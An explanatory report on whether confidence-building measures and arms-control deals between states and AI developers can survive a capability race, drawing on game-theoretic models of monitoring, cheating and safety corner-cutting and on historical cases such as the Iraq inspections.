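# Whether confidence-building measures can hold under AI capability races

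## What are confidence-building measures, and what is an AI capability race?

A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a step rivals take to prevent a conflict that neither intends, by sharing information, giving notice, allowing observation or following rules of conduct. The practice took shape in the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union opened a hotline between their leaders in 1963 and agreed on rules for encounters between their warships in 1972. The term entered diplomatic language after the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, according to *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2024), a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute. Since about 2020, researchers and diplomats have proposed similar measures for artificial intelligence.

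States and companies are competing to build stronger AI. In a capability race, each party speeds up development because it fears that a rival will get ahead. Hurried systems are more likely to fail, so the race gives rivals a reason to want warnings and rules. But it also gives each of them a reason to keep its capabilities secret and to ignore any rule that slows it down.

### Confidence-building and arms control

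Confidence-building measures (CBMs) have no universally accepted definition, as Romansky (2025) notes in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence*. Much of the later work on AI draws on Horowitz and Scharre (2021), whose *AI and International Stability* was written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It defines CBMs as actions that states take, alone or together, to build trust and prevent inadvertent war, usually through transparency, notification and monitoring. Arms control, by contrast, covers agreements to forgo developing, producing, fielding or using certain weapons. A state that warns its neighbour of a tank exercise has adopted a CBM and keeps all its tanks, whereas an arms control treaty might require it to scrap some of them. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) make the same distinction in *AI Researchers Must Help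 Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*.

The distinction is not always clear in practice. Puscas includes a class of "constraint" CBMs, such as the Vienna Document of 1999. This European agreement limited the number of exercises with more than 40,000 troops or 900 battle tanks that could take place in three years, which restricted an army's activities but not its size.

A rule of conduct governs how forces or systems behave but leaves each party free to build what it likes. A capability limit caps what a party may build, train or deploy. In a race, this difference matters more than what the agreement is called, because a capability limit requires a party that fears falling behind to give up the capabilities it is racing for.

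### Four kinds of measure and their AI versions

Horowitz and Scharre take a list of four kinds of CBM from the scholar Marie-France Desjardins: information-sharing and communication, inspections and observers, "rules of the road" for military operations, and limits on readiness and operations. Most of their own AI proposals fit one of these categories, though they do not classify them this way.

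In a simple case of information-sharing, a defence ministry would publish how it tests AI systems before fielding them, without technical details of any one system. The idea is modelled on legal reviews of new weapons, which the US military urges other states to conduct strictly, though it does not share its own. The drawback is that a rival that learns to test well will field AI that works better. Horowitz and Scharre leave open whether a reliable enemy system or an accident-prone one is the greater danger.

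Companies can share information too. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) is the proceedings of a workshop hosted by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley. It proposes crisis hotlines, the sharing of incident reports, and system cards, in which a developer describes a model's abilities and risks. Either AI companies or governments could adopt these measures.

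Horowitz and Scharre propose no AI measure involving inspections or observers. An inspector can count missiles but can't read an autonomous system's programming by examining it from the outside. The closest measure may be the joint red teaming that Shoker and colleagues suggest, in which experts from several organisations attack a model to find its weaknesses. This would at least let outsiders work with the system itself.

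An international agreement on incidents between autonomous systems would set rules for how uncrewed ships and aircraft behave in contested areas. A large part of the case for it is that everyone nearby can see a system's behaviour, but not its code. States could also tell each other about planned deployments and set up a hotline for incidents. One possible rule is a "shoot-second" posture, under which an autonomous system fires only if someone fires on it first. If every state adopted this rule, no autonomous system would start a fight. A state could also announce the rule on its own, without a treaty. Horowitz and Scharre also suggest marking autonomous systems with paint, lights or radio signals that show how autonomous they are. This measure looks weaker because a state could use false markings.

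States could limit operations by declaring some areas off-limits to autonomous systems, such as a demilitarised zone or an airliner flight path. But escalation is most likely in areas that two states both claim, and a state that keeps its drones out of such an area may seem to weaken its own claim.

Nuclear states could promise that a human will make every launch decision, or agree not to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed bombers and submarines. The second measure looks like arms control under Horowitz and Scharre's own definition, because states would agree not to field a weapon. They see it more as a promise not to pursue a dangerous use of AI than as a restriction on current capabilities. As of 2021, they knew of no nuclear state that deployed such a platform.

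Most of the listed measures require states to give up little. Horowitz and Scharre warn that a state that cut its military AI programme because it trusted a code of conduct would suffer if others cheated, and they expect this risk to push states towards informal codes that do not limit capabilities. If they are right, a racing state would have little reason to break most of these measures, but the measures would also do little to slow the race.

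### The security dilemma and three AI races

The security dilemma is the usual explanation of why states race even when racing leaves them worse off. Robert Jervis defined it in 1978 as a situation in which what one state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, applies the idea to the speed of war. Suppose one state automates its defences so that they react in seconds. A neighbour whose officers still need minutes is now at a disadvantage, so it automates too. The first state loses its advantage, and both have handed decisions to machines that their commanders may be unable to stop in time, even if neither wanted a war.

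People use "the AI race" to mean at least three competitions, each with different competitors. In one, armed forces compete to adopt AI for drones, targeting and command.

States compete to have the strongest models and, on some accounts, to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) documents the spread of this idea in American politics. In 2024 a US government commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and President Trump has proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. A passage in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) goes further, calling the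 story of a US–China race for global dominance in significant respects a fiction, because a race needs at least two competitors trying to win.

American defence officials believe they are in a race. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told a Senate hearing in May 2026 that the United States had a lead of six to twelve months and had to stay ahead. One side's belief may be enough to start a race, because the other side then has to respond or fall behind.

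Companies compete for the same lead as states. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* presents the view that this is the race to AGI that actually exists, and that most of the companies in it have their headquarters in the United States. Fujimoto and Benz count competition between companies among the main differences between AI and nuclear weapons, whose development governments led.

The difference in parties affects what a government can promise. A defence ministry can accept rules for its own drones, but a government must be willing to regulate a private laboratory before it can promise that the laboratory will slow down. Talk of a race works against such regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites Senator Ted Cruz, who argued that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

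### The dispute over the term "arms race"

Scharre's 2021 article opens with the sentence "There is no AI arms race." He argues that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon, closer to electricity than to a missile.

Scharre also applies a test of military spending from the political scientist Michael Wallace. In an arms race, two or more rivals raise their military spending abnormally fast at the same time because of the pressure they put on each other. Spending normally grows by 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, but in an arms race its growth exceeds 10 per cent and can reach 20 to 25. Scharre compares these rates with an estimate of American spending on military AI research in fiscal year 2020, which was $5 billion, or about 0.7 per cent of the defence budget. Horowitz and Scharre likewise call concerns about an arms race "overblown" and say military AI looks more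 like the routine adoption of a new technology.

The spending argument is much weaker now, at least for the United States. For fiscal year 2027 the Pentagon has requested about $55 billion for drones and autonomous warfare, through an office that had $225 million the year before. The increase is less steep than those figures suggest. Fox News' *Pentagon Request Jumps From $225M To $55B For Drones* describes the money as a broad category covering procurement, research, training and upkeep across the armed services. The 2026 budget also already included $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy, according to the aggregator SoylentNews, citing the trade outlet MeriTalk. From that baseline the increase is roughly fourfold, though the two categories may not match. Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization*, reports a further request of $29.5 billion for AI computing.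 The total defence request is about $1.5 trillion, more than 40 per cent above the previous year and far beyond Wallace's threshold.

This still does not make it an arms race in Wallace's sense. The 2027 figures are requests, and Congress may grant less. They also cover only the United States, whereas Wallace's definition requires abnormal growth in at least two countries at once. The motives are mixed too, since Fox News links the drone money to cheap Iranian drones that wear down expensive defences, while Michael called China "the main adversary". The $55 billion is also under 4 per cent of the total request, so most of the budget's growth lies elsewhere.

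The "routine adoption" argument also still partly holds. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) identifies eight bottlenecks to the rapid transformation the Pentagon wants. *The Business of Military AI* (Ayoub, 2026) describes the Pentagon as spending tens of billions of dollars to adopt new technologies "at breakneck speed". Both may be right, since a military can rush one stage of a programme and move slowly through the rest. Scharre gives the example of the F-35 fighter, which went into production before its first test flight and still took 25 years from conception to operational use.

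*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) restates Scharre's objection, treating it as unresolved, and adds that arms races do not reliably cause war. It also notes that they are most dangerous within an existing rivalry, and the United States and China are competing in AI within one.

For CBMs, the larger problem with the spending test is that it leaves out private investment. Scharre excluded it because most of it does not go into weapons, which is fair when deciding whether to use the term "arms race". But private money pays for much of the work on the strongest models, so a test of military budgets could miss a capability race entirely.

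Scharre thought the competition was dangerous even though he considered "arms race" the wrong label for it. He feared a "race to the bottom" on safety, in which militaries skip tests to field AI before their rivals do. Under schedule pressure, developers of the V-22 Osprey, a tiltrotor aircraft, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic hazard. That hazard later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The pressure came from a funding deadline, but fear of a rival could plausibly have the same effect. Romansky argues that although the competition may not be an arms race, the perception of one still affects negotiations over military AI.

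### Three senses of "hold"

Saying that a measure holds can mean that it stays in force, that the parties comply with it, or that it achieves its purpose. A measure can hold in one sense but not another. In 1998 and 2014, the United States and China signed agreements meant to prevent dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft. Horowitz and Scharre report that the incidents continued. The agreements stayed in force but failed, at least in part, to achieve their purpose. We can't tell from a count of incidents whether crews broke the rules or the rules didn't cover what the crews were doing.

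Declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, fail in a different way. States are supposed to file forms about their laboratories, disease outbreaks and vaccine plants. Puscas finds the filing sparse and inconsistent, partly because states lack trained staff but more because they are unwilling. Some states may also report no major changes while their biotechnology industries advance quickly, which gives other states new grounds for doubt.

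Confidence-building measures can also partly succeed. Border agreements between India and China did not prevent the 2020 clashes in the Himalayas. But both sides mostly avoided firearms, in line with their 1996 and 2005 agreements, and Horowitz and Scharre think this probably kept the death toll down.

Openness about AI testing could fail as the biological declarations did. A ministry might publish its testing procedures every year, as promised, but shorten the tests without disclosing it once it believed a rival was about to deploy.

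## Why do rivals so seldom accept limits that would benefit both?

Two rivals that both limited their arms could often keep the same balance of power for less money. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016. Yet agreements to limit arms are uncommon. *Enemies in Agreement* (Vaynman 2026) counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, which makes them only somewhat more frequent than wars between states. That count uses a broad definition, which includes demilitarised zones, terms that victors imposed on a defeated enemy, and steps against accidental war that are closer to confidence-building measures than to limits.

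The usual explanation is that each side expects the other to cheat in secret. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) consider this incomplete because it doesn't explain why states refuse the access that would expose cheating. A state can't easily prove its intentions, but it can prove that it has no secret missile factory by letting its rival look wherever it wants. With enough access, each side would see cheating as soon as it began, so neither would have to trust the other, and the security dilemma would no longer push them to arm.

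### A deal that relies on spying

Coe and Vaynman answer with a model of two states dividing something both want, such as territory or influence. One, the arming state, may build new weapons, and the other, the watching state, tries to find out whether it does. In every period, the watching state either takes costly action, such as an invasion, sanctions or its own arms build-up, or offers a division. If the arming state accepts the offer, it then decides whether to invest in weapons. The investment may fail, and the state then has to try again. If it succeeds, everyone learns of it, and the arming state can demand a better division from then on.

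Without an agreement, the arming state invests in arms, and the watching state tolerates it, goes to war, or arms in response. All of these outcomes waste resources. Under an agreement, the arming state gives up the investment, and the watching state rewards it with a better offer for as long as it detects no cheating.

A closed deal is an agreement that the watching state checks only by its own means, such as spies, intercepted messages and satellites. In slightly simplified notation, a closed deal is possible when

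δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. λ (lambda) is the chance that one period of investment produces the weapons, so it measures how fast the state can arm. G is the gain from being armed, compared with what the state would get if its rival caught and punished it. The cost of the investment is k. Since the weapons bring no benefit until the next period, the gain is multiplied by δ (delta), a number below 1 that measures the state's patience.

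The left-hand side is what the state risks by cheating. S, the shared saving, is everything the two states keep by avoiding war or an arms race, and it is the most the watching state can offer as a reward. A cheater loses this reward if the investment succeeds, which everyone notices, or if it fails (with probability 1 − λ) and the watching state detects the attempt (with probability τ, or tau). The bracket adds the probabilities of these two cases.

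Suppose that δ = 0.9, S = 1, G = 4 and k = 0.1. If λ = 0.1, the temptation is 0.9 × 0.1 × 4 − 0.1 = 0.26. The left-hand side is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9τ), which reaches 0.26 when τ is about 0.21, so a deal is possible if the watching state has at least about a 21 per cent chance of detecting an attempt. Doubling the speed of arming to λ = 0.2 raises the temptation to 0.62 and nearly triples the required chance of detection, to about 61 per cent.

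These illustrative numbers hold S and G fixed. In the full model, both can change with λ, because a state that arms quickly may also do better without a deal. But the numbers still show the effect that Coe and Vaynman derive, which is that faster arming requires better monitoring.

In an AI race, both sides can build. Coe and Vaynman extend the model to this case in an online appendix and find that the shared saving must outweigh both sides' temptations combined. If both states have the numbers above, with λ = 0.1 and S = 1, the required detection rises from 21 to about 53 per cent. If the saving doubles, as it might when both states would otherwise pay for weapons, 21 per cent is enough again.

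The size of the gain from cheating matters as much as the speed. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons change the balance much more when the other side has none. They also expect deals on warships to be easier to reach than deals on equally powerful cyber weapons. Battleships are large and easy to tell from freighters, and the great powers limited them between the world wars without inspections.

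### When inspection is itself a danger

If the watching state can't detect enough through intelligence, the arming state can admit inspectors, allow overflights or report its activities. Coe and Vaynman call this an open deal. The same condition applies, with a higher τ because the watching state now sees more. But inspectors who come to look for one kind of missile may also learn how to attack the base or what other weapons it holds, which would help the watching state in a war.

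This limits how open a deal can be. The watching state can break an open deal by attacking while its rival is exposed, and the arming state can break it by expelling the inspectors and then arming. The deal has to give each state at least as much as it would get by breaking it. More openness makes an attack more valuable, and past a certain point, what the two states could get by breaking the deal adds up to more than there is to divide. No offer can then satisfy both, so the arming state refuses that much openness.

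Suppose, keeping the earlier numbers, that the arming state can safely let the chance of detection rise to 50 per cent. If λ = 0.1, any inspections that bring the chance of detection to between 21 and 50 per cent will support a deal. If λ = 0.2, the watching state needs 61 per cent, so no deal is possible, although both states would save money from one. Inspection good enough to prove compliance may also reveal secrets that weaken the inspected state, a problem known as the transparency–security trade-off.

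Coe and Vaynman also argue that if inspections revealed nothing of military use, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. This would hold even if the arming state could quickly build a decisive weapon and its rival could respond only slowly. With perfect monitoring, the rival would learn of the cheating immediately and respond no more slowly than it would have without a deal. It therefore risks nothing by agreeing, and both states save the cost of arming and of responding to it.

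This result depends on Coe and Vaynman's assumption that each period is short, so that a state has only a small chance of finishing its weapons before its rival can react. In the illustration, the required detection reaches 100 per cent when λ is about 0.28, and at higher values of λ even perfect monitoring is not enough. Whether AI fits the assumption depends on how far a developer could get between inspections.

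The severity of the trade-off depends on what inspectors have to visit. A ban on producing nuclear material means inspecting a few large plants, where production is slow and hard to disguise. If production were allowed, a ban on turning the material into bombs would mean inspecting many military bases for a small activity that looks like ordinary explosives testing. Coe and Vaynman use this difference to explain the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which provided for thorough monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but no monitoring of the bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Access to the bases would also have helped the United States choose targets, so Iran might have rejected an agreement that closed what critics saw as a loophole.

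The secret a state wants to protect may be a weakness. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its forces partly because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. The First Lord of the Admiralty referred to the "bareness of the cupboard", and ministers feared that France would lose faith in Britain's promise to defend it.

A neutral third party could ease the trade-off by inspecting a state and reporting only whether it was complying, provided that both sides trusted the third party and neither could plant spies in it. Better sensors could make inspections unnecessary. Open societies should also find it easier to make deals with each other, because so much about them is already public, but the United States and China are not both open societies.

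A public offer of inspections is weak evidence that a state would accept them. Coe and Vaynman report that during the Cold War the United States sometimes proposed inspections that it would have considered unsafe at home, expecting the Soviet Union to refuse and hoping to gain the moral high ground.

### Iraq, 1990–2003

After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council passed Resolution 687, which ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and offered to lift sanctions in return. The resolution placed the burden of proof on Iraq, as the Arms Control Association explains. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency and a new UN commission, UNSCOM, were to check Iraq's declarations.

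We now know that Iraq had suspended its programmes to build weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It had no such weapons when the United States invaded in 2003. Both countries would have been better off if Iraq had proved that it was disarmed and the United States had left it alone.

A closed deal with Iraq had little chance. Iraq had come close to a nuclear weapon before the 1991 Gulf War and still had the scientists, so it could have rearmed fairly quickly. American intelligence had also missed much of the nuclear programme before the war. For years afterward, Iraq hid parts of that programme and most of its biological one, and inspectors found them only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family dispute. By 2002, American analysts were relying almost entirely on presumption when they concluded that Iraq was still seeking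 weapons, because they expected it to hide the evidence well.

An open deal would have required inspectors to go almost anywhere. Coe and Vaynman argue that this was feasible, because American investigators did search Iraq thoroughly after the invasion, at modest cost and during an insurgency. But the United States was also trying to overthrow Saddam. The CIA had placed agents in the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Saddam lived in palaces large enough to hide weapons work, and the Special Security Office was responsible both for concealing the weapons programmes and for protecting him. Inspectors could not have cleared the palaces or the office without learning a good deal about how to kill him.

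The pattern of Iraq's obstruction supports this account. Captured tapes record Saddam and his officials discussing whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime, and almost all the visits Iraq obstructed involved palaces or security sites. Coe and Vaynman find no evidence for the popular alternative explanation that Saddam wanted Iran to believe he still had the weapons.

Weak penalties probably contributed to Saddam's obstruction of inspectors. According to an article in The Foreign Service Journal (2010), he learned early that if he delayed inspectors for an hour or two while his men "cleansed" a site, the worst he faced was continued sanctions and very limited strikes. In the early years he also had real programmes to hide. Weak penalties explain why he could obstruct inspectors at little risk, but not why he kept doing so at those particular sites after the programmes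 had stopped. The trade-off seems to explain that better.

Iraq differs in one respect from Coe and Vaynman's model, which assumes that each side knows how dangerous openness would be for the other. Most senior American officials did not realise what the inspections meant for Saddam's safety and took his refusals as proof that he had weapons. The Foreign Service Journal suggests that he misjudged them too, believing that Washington must already know the true state of his programmes. Laboratories that refuse inspection to protect commercial or military secrets could likewise give a rival government the wrong impression that they are hiding something dangerous.

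Coe and Vaynman also claim that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war. This is harder to accept because they treat American policy as largely aimed at Iraq's weapons. If removing Saddam was also a goal in itself, proof of disarmament might not have saved him.

In the Arms Control Association's *Disarming Iraq*, a panel discussion held before the invasion, Daryl Kimball said that inspectors had eliminated most of Iraq's prohibited capabilities even without its full cooperation. Ritter (2000) recounts in *The Case for Iraq's Qualitative Disarmament* that the inspectors left at the end of 1998 and that the Security Council created a successor body a year later. So the inspections largely disarmed Iraq but gave no one the reassurance that a measure meant to prevent war needed to provide.

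### Dual-use technology and the position of AI

Almost every technology has both civilian and military uses, yet states have managed to limit only some of them. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, try to explain why by rating technologies on two scales.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a military use of a technology from a civilian one. It depends on physical features such as size, on whether military and civilian versions are developed differently, on how states deploy them, and on how quickly a state can convert one into the other. When distinguishability is low, the watching state needs more information to detect cheating.

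Integration is how deeply a technology is built into the armed forces and the economy. It is high when the technology has many uses and each additional unit is cheap. Inspecting a highly integrated technology does more damage because inspectors will see much that has nothing to do with the agreement, including trade secrets.

The two scales give four combinations:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
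| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: few obstacles to limits | Warships, aircraft, armoured vehicles: limits checked by intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear material: limits with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, satellites since about 1970: almost no limits |

Nuclear technology shows that intrusive inspections need not expose a country's wider military secrets. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so inspectors have to go inside. But nuclear plants are separate from most other military and industrial activity, so inspectors learn little there about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that inspections would let the Soviet Union steal nuclear technology, but they did not mention any wider military risk.

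Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right combination the "dead zone". Satellites are a useful test because they moved into it. In the 1960s they had few uses, and American intelligence could usually tell what a Soviet satellite was for. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections. During the 1970s, satellites became important to ordinary military operations and commerce, and new spacecraft could approach a satellite either to repair it or to sabotage it. The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons, and failed each time. Soviet negotiators wanted the Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Americans insisted that it was civilian but found no way to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify, and that inspections could disclose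 too much.

Relations between the superpowers also worsened in those years, so it is hard to say how much of the failure was due to the technology. Vaynman and Volpe reply that the talks had stalled over the shuttle before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and that the same governments signed a missile agreement in June 1979.

Vaynman and Volpe's wider evidence covers 24 technologies and 29 episodes, but it is weaker than it looks. Only five of the technologies fall in the dead zone, and they did the rating themselves. States reached one agreement there, the Biological Weapons Convention, but it also counts in favour of the theory because its verification problems made it a poor agreement. If having no treaty and having a weak one both support the theory, only a well-verified treaty could have counted against it.

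Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. Any sign that a system has a military purpose would probably be deep inside its code, so inspectors would need access to its inner workings. AI is also spreading through armies and economies as part of many other products, and inspecting one algorithm might reveal something about all of those products. They conclude that international limits on military AI will fail even after its effects become clearer. They recommend that states try to manage behaviour instead, since outsiders can observe it. But states can then respond to a violation only after the damage is done.

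This is an argument for rules of conduct over capability limits. The closed-deal condition also favors such rules, because breaking a rule about how drones approach a border brings little gain and others are likely to notice.

The pessimism about capability limits may go too far. Vaynman and Volpe studied weapons and weapon platforms and deliberately left out technologies that only improve other weapons, which is how they describe AI, so their conclusion about AI is an extrapolation. They also have in mind limits on military uses, whereas a cap on all very large AI systems would not require anyone to distinguish military systems from civilian ones. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the 1920s, a ban on all motor vehicles, which would have been easy to monitor but would have deprived the civilian economy of cars and lorries. A cap on AI would likewise deprive the civilian economy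 of useful systems, and the harm would grow as more of the economy came to depend on the strongest models.

### Domestic politics as a rival explanation

Many scholars of arms control have looked for the main obstacle inside governments. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that inspection problems matter only once both sides are open to a deal in principle, and that today's great powers are not. Their leaders do not think the absence of agreements does much harm. Their Cold War predecessors became alarmed only after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and nothing comparable has happened since. Leaders also fear that if they seem eager for an agreement, they will have to make concessions on other issues, such as Ukraine. In the United States, part of Congress would probably oppose any agreement as not worth the concessions.

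The same reasoning can affect a confidence-building measure that imposes no limits. Weisiger suggests that the more Americans stress the importance of a hotline with China, the more Beijing can show its resolve by not answering.

Coe and Vaynman accept that domestic opposition is real but think it results largely from the trade-off. In their view, hawks and doves disagree mainly about how likely the other side is to cheat and how much harm it could do. If inspections were harmless, a government could adopt whatever level of monitoring its most suspicious faction demanded. Similarly, they argue that politicians who want superiority over a rival should still prefer to get it as cheaply as possible.

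A 1984 dispute within the US government, described in their appendix, fits this reply. During talks on banning chemical weapons, the Office of the Secretary of Defense favoured unimpeded inspections of all government facilities. The intelligence agencies, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the State Department objected because this would have opened secret American sites to Soviet inspectors.

The reply works well against critics who worry about cheating, but less well against Weisiger, who argues that leaders hesitate because they underestimate what an agreement would save and hold out for a larger share. Better inspections would not change either tendency. In the model, by contrast, both states know what they would save, and disagreement over who gets the larger share can't prevent a deal.

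In her later book, Vaynman gives domestic politics a larger role. She argues that political upheaval in a rival country, such as a new leader, a changed cabinet or public unrest, makes agreements more likely even when nobody knows whether the change is for the better. A state that is 90 per cent sure its rival would cheat sees no point in negotiating. If upheaval lowers that figure towards 50 per cent, an agreement becomes worth the risk, provided it includes intrusive monitoring. Vaynman calls this path "risking". In the other path, "hedging", states that trusted each other enough to manage without a written agreement become less sure after upheaval and write one, usually with light provisions such as self-reporting.

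The book is compatible with the earlier model, because the trade-off can determine which agreements are possible while upheaval affects when states try for one. The two paths offer different prospects for AI. A hedging agreement resembles a CBM and requires little access, but it suits states that already expect restraint from each other, and the United States and China hardly do. Rivals who expect cheating would have to take the risking path, which requires intrusive monitoring that Vaynman and Volpe think states will refuse to allow for AI.

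## When do racing rivals hold back, and does openness help?

States often refuse inspections because a rival could use the information in a war. In a technology race, openness carries another risk, because a competitor that learns how close the race is may cut corners on safety to win. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found this effect in a small mathematical model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Many confidence-building measures are based on the opposite assumption, that rivals behave more carefully when they know more about each other.

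In the model, each team has a capability x, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ (mu). The team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the team down, so its score is x − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that harms everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − η, where η (eta) measures enmity. At full enmity (η = 1), a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

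The risk of disaster depends on what the teams know about each other's capabilities and their own. For two teams at full enmity with μ = 2, the formulas give a risk of zero if neither team knows even its own capability. The risk is 33 per cent if each team knows only its own, and 42 per cent if each also knows the other's. With five teams that all know each other's capabilities, it reaches 67 per cent.

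A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners only if it is weak, so the winner is reckless only if every team is weak. When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader cuts corners whenever the runner-up is close, even if both are strong. At full enmity, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of only 0.3, because a runner-up that dropped all precautions would otherwise overtake it.

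Less hostile teams can benefit from openness. With η = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the risk is 67 per cent if the teams know each other's capabilities and 78 per cent if each knows only its own. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest more sharing where enmity is low and more secrecy where it is high, though they note that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

The zero-risk case requires that teams not know their own prospects. In 2013, "Racing to the Precipice" suggested that this was close to the real position of AI researchers, who knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

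### Decisiveness

In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck, because research is uncertain and a weaker state sometimes gets there first. State i's performance is kᵢ = xᵢ − sᵢ, and its chance of beating state j is

P(i wins) = exp(m·kᵢ) / [exp(m·kᵢ) + exp(m·kⱼ)]

The number m is decisiveness, which measures how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. A state whose performance is 0.25 higher than its rival's wins 56 per cent of the time if m = 1, 73 per cent if m = 4 and 92 per cent if m = 10. Its expected payoff is

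uᵢ = sᵢ·P(i wins) + (1 − η)·sⱼ·P(j wins)

The simplest case to solve is the one in which both states know both capabilities and enmity is full. The second term disappears, and each state maximises its own safety level multiplied by its chance of winning, P. Suppose it lowers s by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε·m·P(1 − P), and each extra win is worth s. But it also loses ε·P, because its AI is now more likely to fail in the cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

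s = 1 / [m(1 − P)]

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. Equal rivals each win half the time, so they choose s = min(1, 2/m). At m = 2 both are completely safe and the disaster risk is zero. At m = 4 they choose 0.5, and the risk is 50 per cent. At m = 10 it is 80 per cent.

Now suppose m = 4 and both states know that one has a capability 0.69 higher than the other's. The leader chooses a safety level of about 0.83 and wins about 70 per cent of the time. The laggard chooses about 0.36, which is lower than either state would choose if they were equal, but it wins only 30 per cent of the time. The disaster risk is 1 − (0.70 × 0.83 + 0.30 × 0.36), or about 31 per cent. These figures are this report's own calculations from the model's equations and do not appear in the article.

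### When openness helps and when it harms

When capabilities are public, rivals know which of these situations they are in. They compete less if they learn that they are far apart and race harder if they learn that they are close. Which effect is larger depends mainly on decisiveness (m). Emery-Xu and colleagues average over all possible pairs of rivals, with η = 0.9 and μ = 1.44, and find that public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6 and more dangerous above it. At low decisiveness, close rivals gain little by cutting corners, so knowing that they are close does little harm. A weak state that can see it is far behind also has less reason to take risks.

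They expect decisiveness to be low early in a field's development, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high near the end. The atomic bomb is their example. In 1939–40, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, American and British officials were much more confident that a bomb was possible, and secrecy and spending increased. The United States went ahead with its first test even though the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere.

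If this pattern holds for AI, an agreement to disclose capabilities could reduce danger for years and then increase it, even if neither side breaks a rule. The effect depends on states' beliefs about how decisive the race is, so exaggerated claims of rapid progress could cause the same harm.

The other historical evidence is less convincing. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his factories were making missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to build its own. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that reliable information might have prevented this race. But the United States kept building after it learned that it was ahead. By 1961 it knew that it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union only 4, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. The case also concerns how many missiles a state built,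 and only indirectly how carefully it built them.

Reliable information about AI may be harder to provide than a count of missiles. Rendall and colleagues point out that measurements of AI capabilities are imprecise and often wrong, so two governments may look at the same evidence and disagree about who is ahead. Knowledge of who is ahead would then be somewhere between private and public, even after a disclosure.

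Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's tests can cause a disaster too, as could happen with AI if several developers release powerful systems. Risk is higher in these races, partly because each state gains less from its own caution when its rival's carelessness can still harm it. Similarly, a state that greatly fears a disaster becomes less careful when its rival fears one less.

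The model leaves out agreements. Each state chooses its safety level once, and neither can promise to hold back if the other does. Where agreements are possible, information also lets a state make its restraint depend on what it sees the other doing. Information matters for this reason in Coe and Vaynman's model, where a better chance of detecting cheating makes more deals possible. So the warning about openness late in a race applies most clearly to states that reveal their progress without agreeing to limit it.

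States could instead share methods for making AI safer, but this also calls for caution. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models when states deploy technologies before learning to control them. It finds that when competitors are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies, work to make those technologies safer can partly or wholly defeat its purpose, because states respond to the lower risk by deploying systems they would otherwise have held back.

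### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

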